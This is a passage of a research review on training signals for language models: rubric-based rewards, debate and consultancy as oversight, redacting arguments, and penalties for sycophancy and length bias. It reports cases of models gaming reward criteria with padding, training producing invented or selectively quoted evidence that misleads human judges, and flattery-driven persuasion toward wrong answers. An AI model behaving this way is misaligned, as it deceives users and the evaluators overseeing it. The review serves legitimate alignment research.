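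Rubrics have nevertheless produced better policies than the alternatives in several studies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of the best known. Viswanathan and colleagues turned each instruction into a checklist, with a program verifying some items and a model judging the rest. Theirs was the only method tested that improved the policy on every benchmark, and it beat training on reward models fitted to preferences. Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into mandatory, important, bonus and penalty items. In medicine and science, their policies did better than ones trained on Likert ratings, where an evaluator gives the whole response one score on a fixed scale.

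Rezaei and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on everyday questions and on expert science and mathematics problems, and a separate model judged the results. AlpacaEval is a public test of how well models follow instructions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training signal | Everyday questions, win rate | Expert questions, win rate | AlpacaEval, win rate | GPQA, accuracy |
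|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.9% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| One overall score | 51.3% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 34.5% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 52.8% | 46.4% | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| Rubrics written by people | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 36.2% |
| Human rubrics plus criteria added in training | 68.2% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 38.1% |

Human-written rubrics did better than a single overall score on every measure, and much better on the everyday questions. Model-written rubrics did only slightly better than a single score on most measures, and worse on AlpacaEval. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the criteria people choose, and less from splitting the judgment into parts.

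These results do not contradict *JudgmentBench*. Rezaei and colleagues compared rubrics with absolute ratings, which are harder for people and models to give consistently than comparisons. Their evaluators were models, which can lack knowledge that an expert's rubric supplies. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study already had that knowledge, so the rubric mostly restricted how they could use it.

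Supporters of rubrics also argue that separate criteria carry more information than a single comparison. A comparison between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit. Ten yes-or-no criteria applied to both can convey up to 20 bits. The real figure is lower, because criteria overlap and most responses meet the easy ones. A criterion that 95 percent of responses meet conveys about 0.3 bits per response.

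Most of this detail is also lost before it reaches the policy. The usual formula adds the criteria up into one number, even though Chen and colleagues contrast rubrics with rewards that do this. The policy is trained on scores such as 0.70 and 1.00, which don't show which criteria each response met. The sum can still be useful because it separates responses more finely than a single vote, and the developer can use the individual judgments to see which criteria the policy is failing or exploiting. The *CARMO* theorem, which Chen and colleagues cite as a further argument against single scores, concerns fixed lists of criteria, so it counts at least as much against rubrics.

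A stronger mathematical argument comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks*. They treat each criterion as a voter who says which of two responses is better, and prove that

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−E² / 2V)

Here E measures how strongly the criteria's weighted votes favour the better response on average, and V is the variance of their combined error. The bound requires every criterion to favour the better response more often than not, and no two criteria to make identical errors.

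Suppose each criterion picks the better response 70 percent of the time and all criteria have equal weight. Rounding the variance of each criterion's error up to 1 gives the following bound.

| Number of criteria | Maximum error if mistakes are unrelated | Maximum error if mistakes have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 66% |
| 20 | 20% | 58% |
| 40 | 4% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 45% |

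These are upper bounds, and the true error rates may be much lower. The table shows why many mediocre criteria can be accurate when combined, and how quickly the benefit shrinks when they share mistakes. Criteria that reward extra content probably share mistakes, because a long, rambling response can satisfy many of them at once.

Training can also undermine the bound's main assumption. A criterion such as "mentions an emergency fund" may favour the better response among ordinary answers, since careful advisers tend to mention one. Once the policy learns to mention one every time, the criterion no longer distinguishes good advice from bad. If the policy instead mentions one more often in weak answers than in strong ones, the criterion will favour the worse response.

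### Writing criteria after seeing responses

Shen and colleagues also measured how much a rubric's author needs to see. They had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses in JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and in PPE, a large set of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | JudgeBench accuracy | PPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
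| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the question alone was worse than no rubric. The method starts from eight sample responses, and if more than two of them satisfy a criterion, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. It discards criteria that overlap or that score a weaker model's answers above a stronger model's, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. The PPE figures need some caution because Chatbot Arena's voters also reward unwarranted validation, and a rubric could match their votes more closely by rewarding it too.

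A rubric fixed before anyone has seen a response is best protected from the policy's influence, but in this experiment it was also the least informative. Shen and colleagues compromise by taking sample responses from other models, so that the rubric's writer learns how answers differ without reading the policy's own.

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training. At each step, their system pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A second model lists the differences between the responses in each pair and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that prompt.

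In the table of training signals above, this raised the win rate on everyday questions from 62.2 to 68.2 percent and on AlpacaEval from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, so longer responses probably account for part of the gain. When the second model saw only one response at a time and could not compare responses, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1 percent instead of 55.0.

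Some of the new criteria penalize padding; one, for example, requires responses to avoid listing too much. Rubric writers find such faults hard to anticipate but easy to describe once they appear in a policy's responses. However, the policy's own responses now help determine what earns credit. If the policy starts adding confident predictions about the stock market, the second model might treat them as a fault or as an improvement. The instructions call for criteria that separate helpful responses from "those gaming the system", but the experiments don't measure how often the second model gets this wrong.

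Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, keep the list of criteria fixed but change when each one takes effect. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares the policy's responses in pairs, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. On short fiction, the trained model beat the original in 73.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 57.5 percent for a model trained on a static rubric with absolute scores.

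With the static rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' quality soon stopped improving. Comparisons postpone this problem because a response can't win just by meeting criteria that all the others meet too. Because the policy can't add criteria to the list, the method is more insulated from the policy's influence than Rezaei and colleagues' approach, but it also can't recover a quality that the list never contained.

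### A rubric for one user

None of these repairs ensures that a rubric reflects the person asking. A developer can do that by having a person or another model read the user's message and write criteria for that user. For the contract worker, the criteria might include "keeps enough cash to cover several months after March", which Response A meets and Response B does not.

The new criterion changes the result only if it has a large weight. Response A started with 14 of the 20 available points and Response B with all 20, so A wins only if the new criterion is worth more than 6 points. No other criterion is worth more than 5. An author who adds a criterion for the user's situation but gives it a modest weight will therefore often leave the ranking unchanged, even when that situation should decide the answer.

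A user-specific rubric also lets the developer give the evaluator facts from the user's message without the user's opinions. The rubric's author reads the whole message, but the evaluator sees only the question, the response and the criteria. The evaluator then learns that this user needs cash after March, but not that the user believes markets won't fall. The developer can inspect the criteria before using them and delete one such as "respects the user's confidence in the market", which would reward agreement, as some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics did. But if the rubric's author overlooks the contract, the evaluator can't notice the omission.

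People can't write a new rubric for every conversation, so models would have to write most of them. Ma, Gao and colleagues had encouraging success with model-written lists of a user's criteria. But Chen and colleagues describe a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27 percent. The models' rubrics tended to focus on format and length and to neglect unstated requirements, such as whether the user could carry out the advice.

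## What is lost when a response's arguments are removed before scoring?

A developer can instead leave the evaluator free to judge but remove the arguments from the response, so that the evaluator reads only the recommendation. In the savings example, the evaluator would see the advice to keep some cash and repay part of the loan, but not the sentence about earning a guaranteed 6 percent. The response can no longer score well by sounding persuasive, but an evaluator who hadn't thought of the 6 percent return has to judge the advice without considering it.

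An argument points the evaluator to selected evidence. Suppose five facts bear on whether the user should repay a loan or invest, three favouring repayment and two favouring investment, and a response has room for two. A response recommending either option could cite two true facts, so both recommendations would look equally well supported. An evaluator who reads only one response learns something about loans or shares but nothing about which recommendation is better. Checking the cited facts doesn't help, because they are all true and the evaluator needs the ones the response left out.

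### What the deleted text could have told the evaluator

When a user asks for an explanation, the argument is the answer, so removing it leaves nothing to score.

A statement of confidence can help the evaluator choose which answers to check, even though it contains no evidence about the loan. Suppose a policy writes "certainly" in half of its answers, of which 10 percent are wrong, and "probably" in the other half, of which 40 percent are wrong. An evaluator with time to check half of the answers will check the "probably" ones and miss errors in 5 percent of all answers. If the developer deletes both words, the evaluator has to choose at random and will miss errors in 12.5 percent. However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that raters tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive, so training may teach the policy to write "certainly"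 every time. An evaluator who still checks only "probably" answers would then miss every error, or 25 percent of all answers.

Without earlier conversation turns, an evaluator can't tell whether a response repeats a suggestion the user has already tried without success or contradicts the policy's previous response. But earlier turns can also mislead the evaluator. If the policy's first answer included a false claim, a later answer that builds on that claim may seem more credible because the two are consistent.

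### One adviser or two

Researchers have measured the value of arguments by asking judges to choose between two answers after reading no argument, one side's argument or both sides' arguments. Let t be how often a judge accepts a right answer, f how often the judge accepts a wrong one, and c the share of answers that are right. Then

accuracy = c·t + (1 − c)·(1 − f)

A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful the judge is in training. Suppose accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0. If the judge accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, right answers earn t − f more on average. A judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of c, the fraction of answers that are right, which may be high. But t − f is then zero, so the reward doesn't favour right answers.

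*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Language models with access to the full story advised them, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations really came from it. In "consultancy", a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two advisers argued for opposite answers. The researchers capped every transcript at 900 words so that debate didn't give judges more to read.

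| What the judge saw | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | t − f, human judges | t − f, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 60% | 48% | 20 points | −4 points |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% | 56 points | 8 points |
| Two opposing advisers | 88% | 76% | 76 points | 52 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, because t − f is twice the accuracy minus 1 when right and wrong answers are equally common. Even an adviser who was wrong half the time helped the human judges, so removing that adviser's argument would have lowered their accuracy by 18 points, compared with only 6 for the model judges.

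Khan and colleagues then generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With one adviser, this selection made judges less accurate, because it helped the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. The researchers suspect that the models already argued well for correct answers, which left more room to improve the arguments for incorrect ones. With two advisers, more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate.

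*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. Whether they did better with a debate than with no arguments depended on whether the advisers had information the judge lacked. When only the advisers could read the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When judges and advisers had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered the question directly.

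Kenton and colleagues also studied advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to how a policy behaves. The advisers chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions about articles, and judges found them just as convincing when they were wrong. A judge that always agreed with such an adviser would be 88 percent accurate, but its scores would not reward the policy for choosing correct answers over wrong ones. When an opponent argued the other side, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones.

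Neither study trained a policy on the judges' verdicts, so both measured how much arguments help a judge before a policy has learned to exploit that judge.

### Human judges and a stronger adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people with a more capable adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with the model, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about.

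The model persuaded students 76 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. After the conversation, their accuracy on these questions went from 51 to 47 percent, while their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent. The arguments were highly persuasive to these students but did not measurably help them find the right answer.

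The students in that experiment learned after each conversation whether they had answered correctly. In later experiments, some participants got no such feedback. An adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one that had always been right. A rater who scores responses that nobody else has checked also gets no feedback, and so can't learn from experience which kinds of argument to distrust.

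Another of the experiments comes close to testing redaction. Some participants received only a line such as "The correct answer is: A" in place of a conversation. The line was much less persuasive than a conversation, but it was no more persuasive when true than when false. Conversations favoured the truth only among participants who were already very confident in their answers. The model's reasoning therefore seems to have helped people who knew enough to test it, and mostly pushed the others towards whichever answer it supported. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

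These advisers were told to persuade, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the results probably overstate how often an ordinary response misleads a rater. The results also come from a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### When training makes errors more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on feedback produces misleading arguments when nobody asks for them. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, using a reward model fitted either to judgments on the same task or to votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained another small model to write programs, and rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program.

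| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | Judges' overall error rate, before | Judges' overall error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

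Training barely improved the models' correctness. In one example, the untrained model gave a vague case for a wrong answer about open-access publishing. The trained model supported the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the figures showed the answer was right. In other cases, the model selectively quoted real sentences from the passage. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

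These figures are seriously in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Khan and colleagues' results with a single adviser, which don't rely on this code, also support that claim. But Wen and colleagues' numbers can't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

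The programming task also shows a limit of redaction, because its responses contained no arguments to remove. The trained model's faulty programs were themselves misleading, because they were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

### Why arguments help in some experiments and mislead in others

Much of the difference comes from whether anyone argues the other side. A lone adviser has no reason to mention facts that would undermine its answer, but an opponent does. Khan and colleagues found that judges who answered incorrectly after hearing one adviser had most often failed to draw out the key quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier experiments with human advisers, who often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence.

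Opposition is of limited use, though, if the judge can't check what either side says. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their quotation-checking tool would have flagged the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' example, but not the selective ones. Jones and colleagues' students had no such tool and had to judge the adviser's physics by how plausible it sounded.

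Arguments are most useful to evaluators who couldn't have found the decisive step themselves but can recognize it when they see it. Evaluators who can already work out the answer gain little from an argument, as Kenton and colleagues found when judges and advisers had the same information, and those who know almost nothing can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

Ordinary preference training happens to show the evaluator some opposing arguments, because the evaluator compares two responses. If one recommends repaying the loan and the other recommends investing, the evaluator reads a case for each, although neither response answers the other. But both responses usually come from the same policy. If that policy recommends investing 80 percent of the time, two independent responses will disagree in 32 percent of pairs. If training raises that rate to 95 percent, they will disagree in fewer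 than 10 percent. When they agree, the evaluator sees two arguments for the same conclusion and prefers the better-written one, even if the conclusion is wrong. A developer could keep the arguments and restore the opposition by adding a response that defends a different answer.

### Showing a judge other answers

Showing a judge other answers doesn't reliably improve its scores. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models rate the same answers both alone and alongside statements from six invented people. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong one, or split evenly.

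On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B rated right answers higher and wrong answers lower when it saw the arguments than when it saw the answers alone. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and a sixth hardly changed its ratings. An average over all six judges could hide these differences, even though each judge would reward different answers in training.

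The six people mostly stated a view without giving reasons, so their opinions showed a judge that others disagreed but gave it nothing to check. Information that judges had reason to trust helped far more. When four of the models rated answers already known to be right or wrong, the right answers scored 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones on a five-point scale. When the researchers also supplied the correct answer, the difference grew to 3.30 points, and the share of right answers rated 4 or 5 rose from 73.3 to 97.5 percent.

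### Removing earlier turns

Some text can be removed with little loss. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations and had four models write new responses with parts of the history missing. When one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier answers, response quality was often as good as with the full history, and sometimes better. Keeping only the last exchange also did little harm in most cases. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting everything before the current message lowered it a lot.

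One reason is that 36.4 percent of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Another is that old answers can cause a model to make mistakes. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of simplifying data, then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that belonged only to the first, which introduced a bug. In a check of GPT-5.2's responses by another model, about 14 percent of turns contained errors or habits carried over from earlier answers. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length for the three most common types of problem, all 96 problems disappeared, which showed that they came from the content of the old answers rather than the length of the conversation.

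Most of this experiment hid turns only from the model writing the response, while the judge, GPT-5, saw the whole conversation. In one variation, the judge also saw only the user's messages. It then often rated responses written without the earlier answers about as highly as those written with them. The full history may have biased the judge towards responses that matched it, or the judge may have missed real faults without it. For example, one user asked for references and then complained that "the second one is not working". A judge that never saw the list can't tell whether the next response replaces the right item.

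Summaries might also suit evaluators, since they can keep what the policy said earlier without its persuasive wording. But Huang and colleagues tested them only on the models writing responses. Whoever writes the summary also decides which facts to keep.

### Hiding text or penalizing it

Redaction hides text from the evaluator, while a penalty lowers the score of a response that contains it. A developer might use either against unsupported arguments, but they have different effects on what the policy writes. In the idealized formula given earlier, training weights each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward. Split the response into a recommendation a and an argument g. If the developer deletes the argument before scoring, the reward depends only on a, and

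π(g | a) = π₀(g | a)

Training changes what the policy recommends but not how it argues for any given recommendation. If the developer instead subtracts a penalty p whenever the response includes an argument, the odds of including one fall by a factor of e^(p/λ). With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, a policy that included an argument 80 percent of the time before training would do so only 35 percent of the time afterward.

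When arguments are removed before scoring, training never rewards the policy for making them clearer or more accurate, even though users still read them. The hidden text can still change during training, because the same parameters produce both the recommendation and the argument. Penalizing arguments can harm users more directly by removing explanations they need. Penalizing only false arguments avoids some of this harm, but only if the evaluator can tell which arguments are false.

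A penalty may also teach the policy to hide a problem instead of fixing it. A policy that loses reward for giving a bad reason may keep the bad advice and omit the reason, which was the part an evaluator could have caught.

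## Can influence be penalized without discarding the information?

A developer can let the evaluator read everything and then correct the score. In principle, this keeps the information and removes only the reward for influence. But the developer has to work out how much of the score came from influence, and agreement, length and confidence can sway an evaluator while also being signs of a good answer.

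### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It uses the earlier idealized formula, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), but writes β for 1/λ, so a larger β means stronger optimization pressure. This β is unrelated to Frankel and Kartik's weight.

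Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, p is the share of responses that agree before training. Among the responses the policy would write before training, m¹ is the average of exp(βr) for those that agree, and m⁰ is the average for those that don't. After training, the share that agree is

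p·m¹ / (p·m¹ + (1 − p)·m⁰)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m¹ is larger than m⁰.

Suppose a user says that shares always recover within a year, and the policy's responses agree 30 percent of the time. If β = 1 and every agreeing response earns 1 point more than every correcting one, m¹ is e (about 2.72) times m⁰, and training raises the agreement rate to 54 percent. If the initial rate were only 1 percent, it would stay below 3 percent after training, so firm prior knowledge gives a lot of protection.

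Under weak pressure, the direction of change depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, it can depend on a few very highly rewarded responses. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while 95 percent of agreeing responses earn nothing and the other 5 percent, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.2 points, so weak pressure favors corrections, but strong pressure can favor agreement. Which one training favors depends on β.

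| Optimization pressure β | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Penalty needed to prevent a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 26% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 1.5 |

A developer who checked only the average rewards, or tested only a short training run, would expect agreement to fall.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia relate the rewards to raters' choices. If the standard preference formula describes the raters exactly, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds of raters choosing them is positive. A few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If raters choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99 percent of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Light training would then reduce agreement, even though raters favored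 it in most pairs.

To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They instructed a model to endorse the belief in 64 responses and correct it in another 64, then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses to each prompt without those instructions and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N selection). As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

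### The smallest sufficient penalty

The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ*(x) · A(x, y), where λ*(x) = max{0, (1/β) · log(m¹/m⁰)}

On prompts where the user's belief is true, the reward doesn't change. In the first example, m¹/m⁰ is e and β is 1, so the penalty is 1 and agreement returns to 30 percent. If training wouldn't have increased agreement, the penalty is zero.

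Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that agree with the false belief no more often than before training. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a prompt, so training can still favour clear corrections over muddled ones. However, the policy is no less sycophantic than it was before training, and still endorses the claim about shares 30 percent of the time.

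Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady across all false-belief prompts. A steady average can hide large changes on individual prompts. Suppose agreement starts at 30 percent on two prompts, and agreeing earns 2 extra points on the first and none on the second. With β = 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average near 30 percent, but agreement rises to 49 percent on the first prompt and falls to 11 percent on the second.

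This is a mathematical result about idealized training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not train a model with the correction, and they leave open whether it preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than cruder penalties do.

### The price of not knowing which beliefs are false

The targeted penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, the developer might penalize all agreement. Suppose the policy initially agrees with true beliefs 70 percent of the time, and agreement again earns 1 extra point.

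| User's belief | Agreement before training | After training, no penalty | After training, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 30% | 54% | 30% |
| True | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The penalty reduces warranted agreement on true beliefs by 16 points because it is applied without knowing which beliefs are false. If wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing are equally harmful, the blanket penalty is worthwhile only when more than about 41 percent of the beliefs are false. Similarly, a developer who can estimate the chance that a particular belief is false should apply the penalty when that chance is above about 41 percent. Much of the agreement raters reward is with valid claims, so a blanket penalty could easily do more harm than good.

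A developer who knows that a belief is false can often reward the right answer directly, without any penalty. The targeted penalty therefore works best on the prompts where the developer needs it least, unless the policy learns from the labelled prompts to resist false beliefs on unlabelled ones.

The experiment usually cited in support of penalizing agreement used a blanket penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward and used the result to choose the best of up to 32 responses. The responses were comments on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As the number of responses to choose from increased, the chosen comments depended more on the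 user's opinion under the original reward and less under the corrected one.

The result shows that a penalty can reduce sycophancy, but Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful. A user's opinion of a poem is also weak evidence of its quality, so the task included few cases where the penalty could suppress warranted agreement.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could judge correctly without a user's suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the direction in the models' activations that corresponded to agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

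*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, avoids labelling beliefs by using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This scoring rule collects an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Under the stated assumptions, and with enough responses to each prompt, honest answers receive a higher average reward than answers that copy the user's view. The proof compares rewards with the policy's behaviour held fixed, so it doesn't show what behaviour training would produce. An honest answer can also be wrong, so the method would reward a policy for keeping its own wrong answer when the user is right.

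### When length reflects substance

Developers face the same problem when they correct for length, because a longer response can contain more substance as well as more padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore splits judged quality into desirability and "information mass", roughly how much a response tells the reader.

Suppose that a response's length is the sum of its substance S and its padding P, which vary independently and by the same amount. Its true quality is S, but the reward model gives padding half credit:

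reward = S + 0.5P

The developer sees only the total length, S + P, and subtracts some multiple of it from the reward.

| Amount subtracted per unit of length | What remains | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S + 0.5P | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5S | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.25S − 0.25P | 0.71 | 0 |

Removing the reward's whole correlation with length makes the reward worse than not correcting it at all. The best correction leaves a strong correlation, because better answers really are longer here. The developer can't find this correction from rewards and lengths alone, and needs separate evidence about quality.

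*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) aims for rewards that correlate only weakly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, which describes it more accurately than a straight line, and reports gains on several benchmarks. The curve still doesn't separate substance from padding.

Fein and colleagues found a better way to separate influence from information in school mathematics. They compared short and long versions of the same correct solution, which differed mostly in padding. Some newer reward models, trained to resist verbosity, penalized long correct solutions so heavily that they sometimes scored short wrong ones higher. Removing the direction associated with padding reduced this penalty. When the corrected models were used to pick the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1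 to 62.8 percent. On a broader test of reward models, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method requires holding correctness fixed, which is much harder with financial advice.

Expressions of confidence show how much the strength of a correction matters. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They then calculated the correlation between this preference and whether the model had identified the right answer, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship.

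| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal helped the first model, which had a strong bias towards confidence, but discarded useful information from the other two. Removal at half strength made none of the three worse. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's argument for underweighting a signal instead of ignoring it, although this test included no attempt to exploit the reward.

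### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

A correction can also achieve its aim but cause a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty for each token it wrote. At the strongest setting, its average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy changed when the researchers trained the model without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed steady, so a developer who tested only that would have missed both changes.

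One plausible reason is that caveats take up space. A policy that has to keep its answers short can drop "I'm not certain, but", and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

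They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

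Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. So the developer has to examine what the policy writes after optimization. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without causing another.

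### Reward models that ignore chosen cues

Instead of adjusting the final score, a developer can train the reward model to ignore a cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines this goal, called counterfactual invariance, as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Here T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the cue had taken the value z. If the cue is length, changing only the length must not change the reward.

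The developer has to choose a cue that is irrelevant. If the cue is the user's opinion, the reward can't depend on what the user believes, so the evaluator loses the same information as it would under blinding, even though the text is still visible. If the cue is job security, the contract worker and the tenured professor will again get the same financial advice.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Training also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, which the reward model learns to score equally because neither answers it. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general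 test of reward models, improved by up to 5.4 percent, with larger gains on safety and reasoning.

This method assumes that true quality depends only on the listed qualities, so it can miss the same things as a fixed rubric. But the original preferences remain in the training data, so the reward model may still learn to reward some of what the list omits.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to divide its internal representation of a response into two parts and calculate the reward from only the first. The second part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length and flattery, and training pushes anything that helps predict the raters' choices out of it. The paper reports better policies in mathematics and dialogue and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

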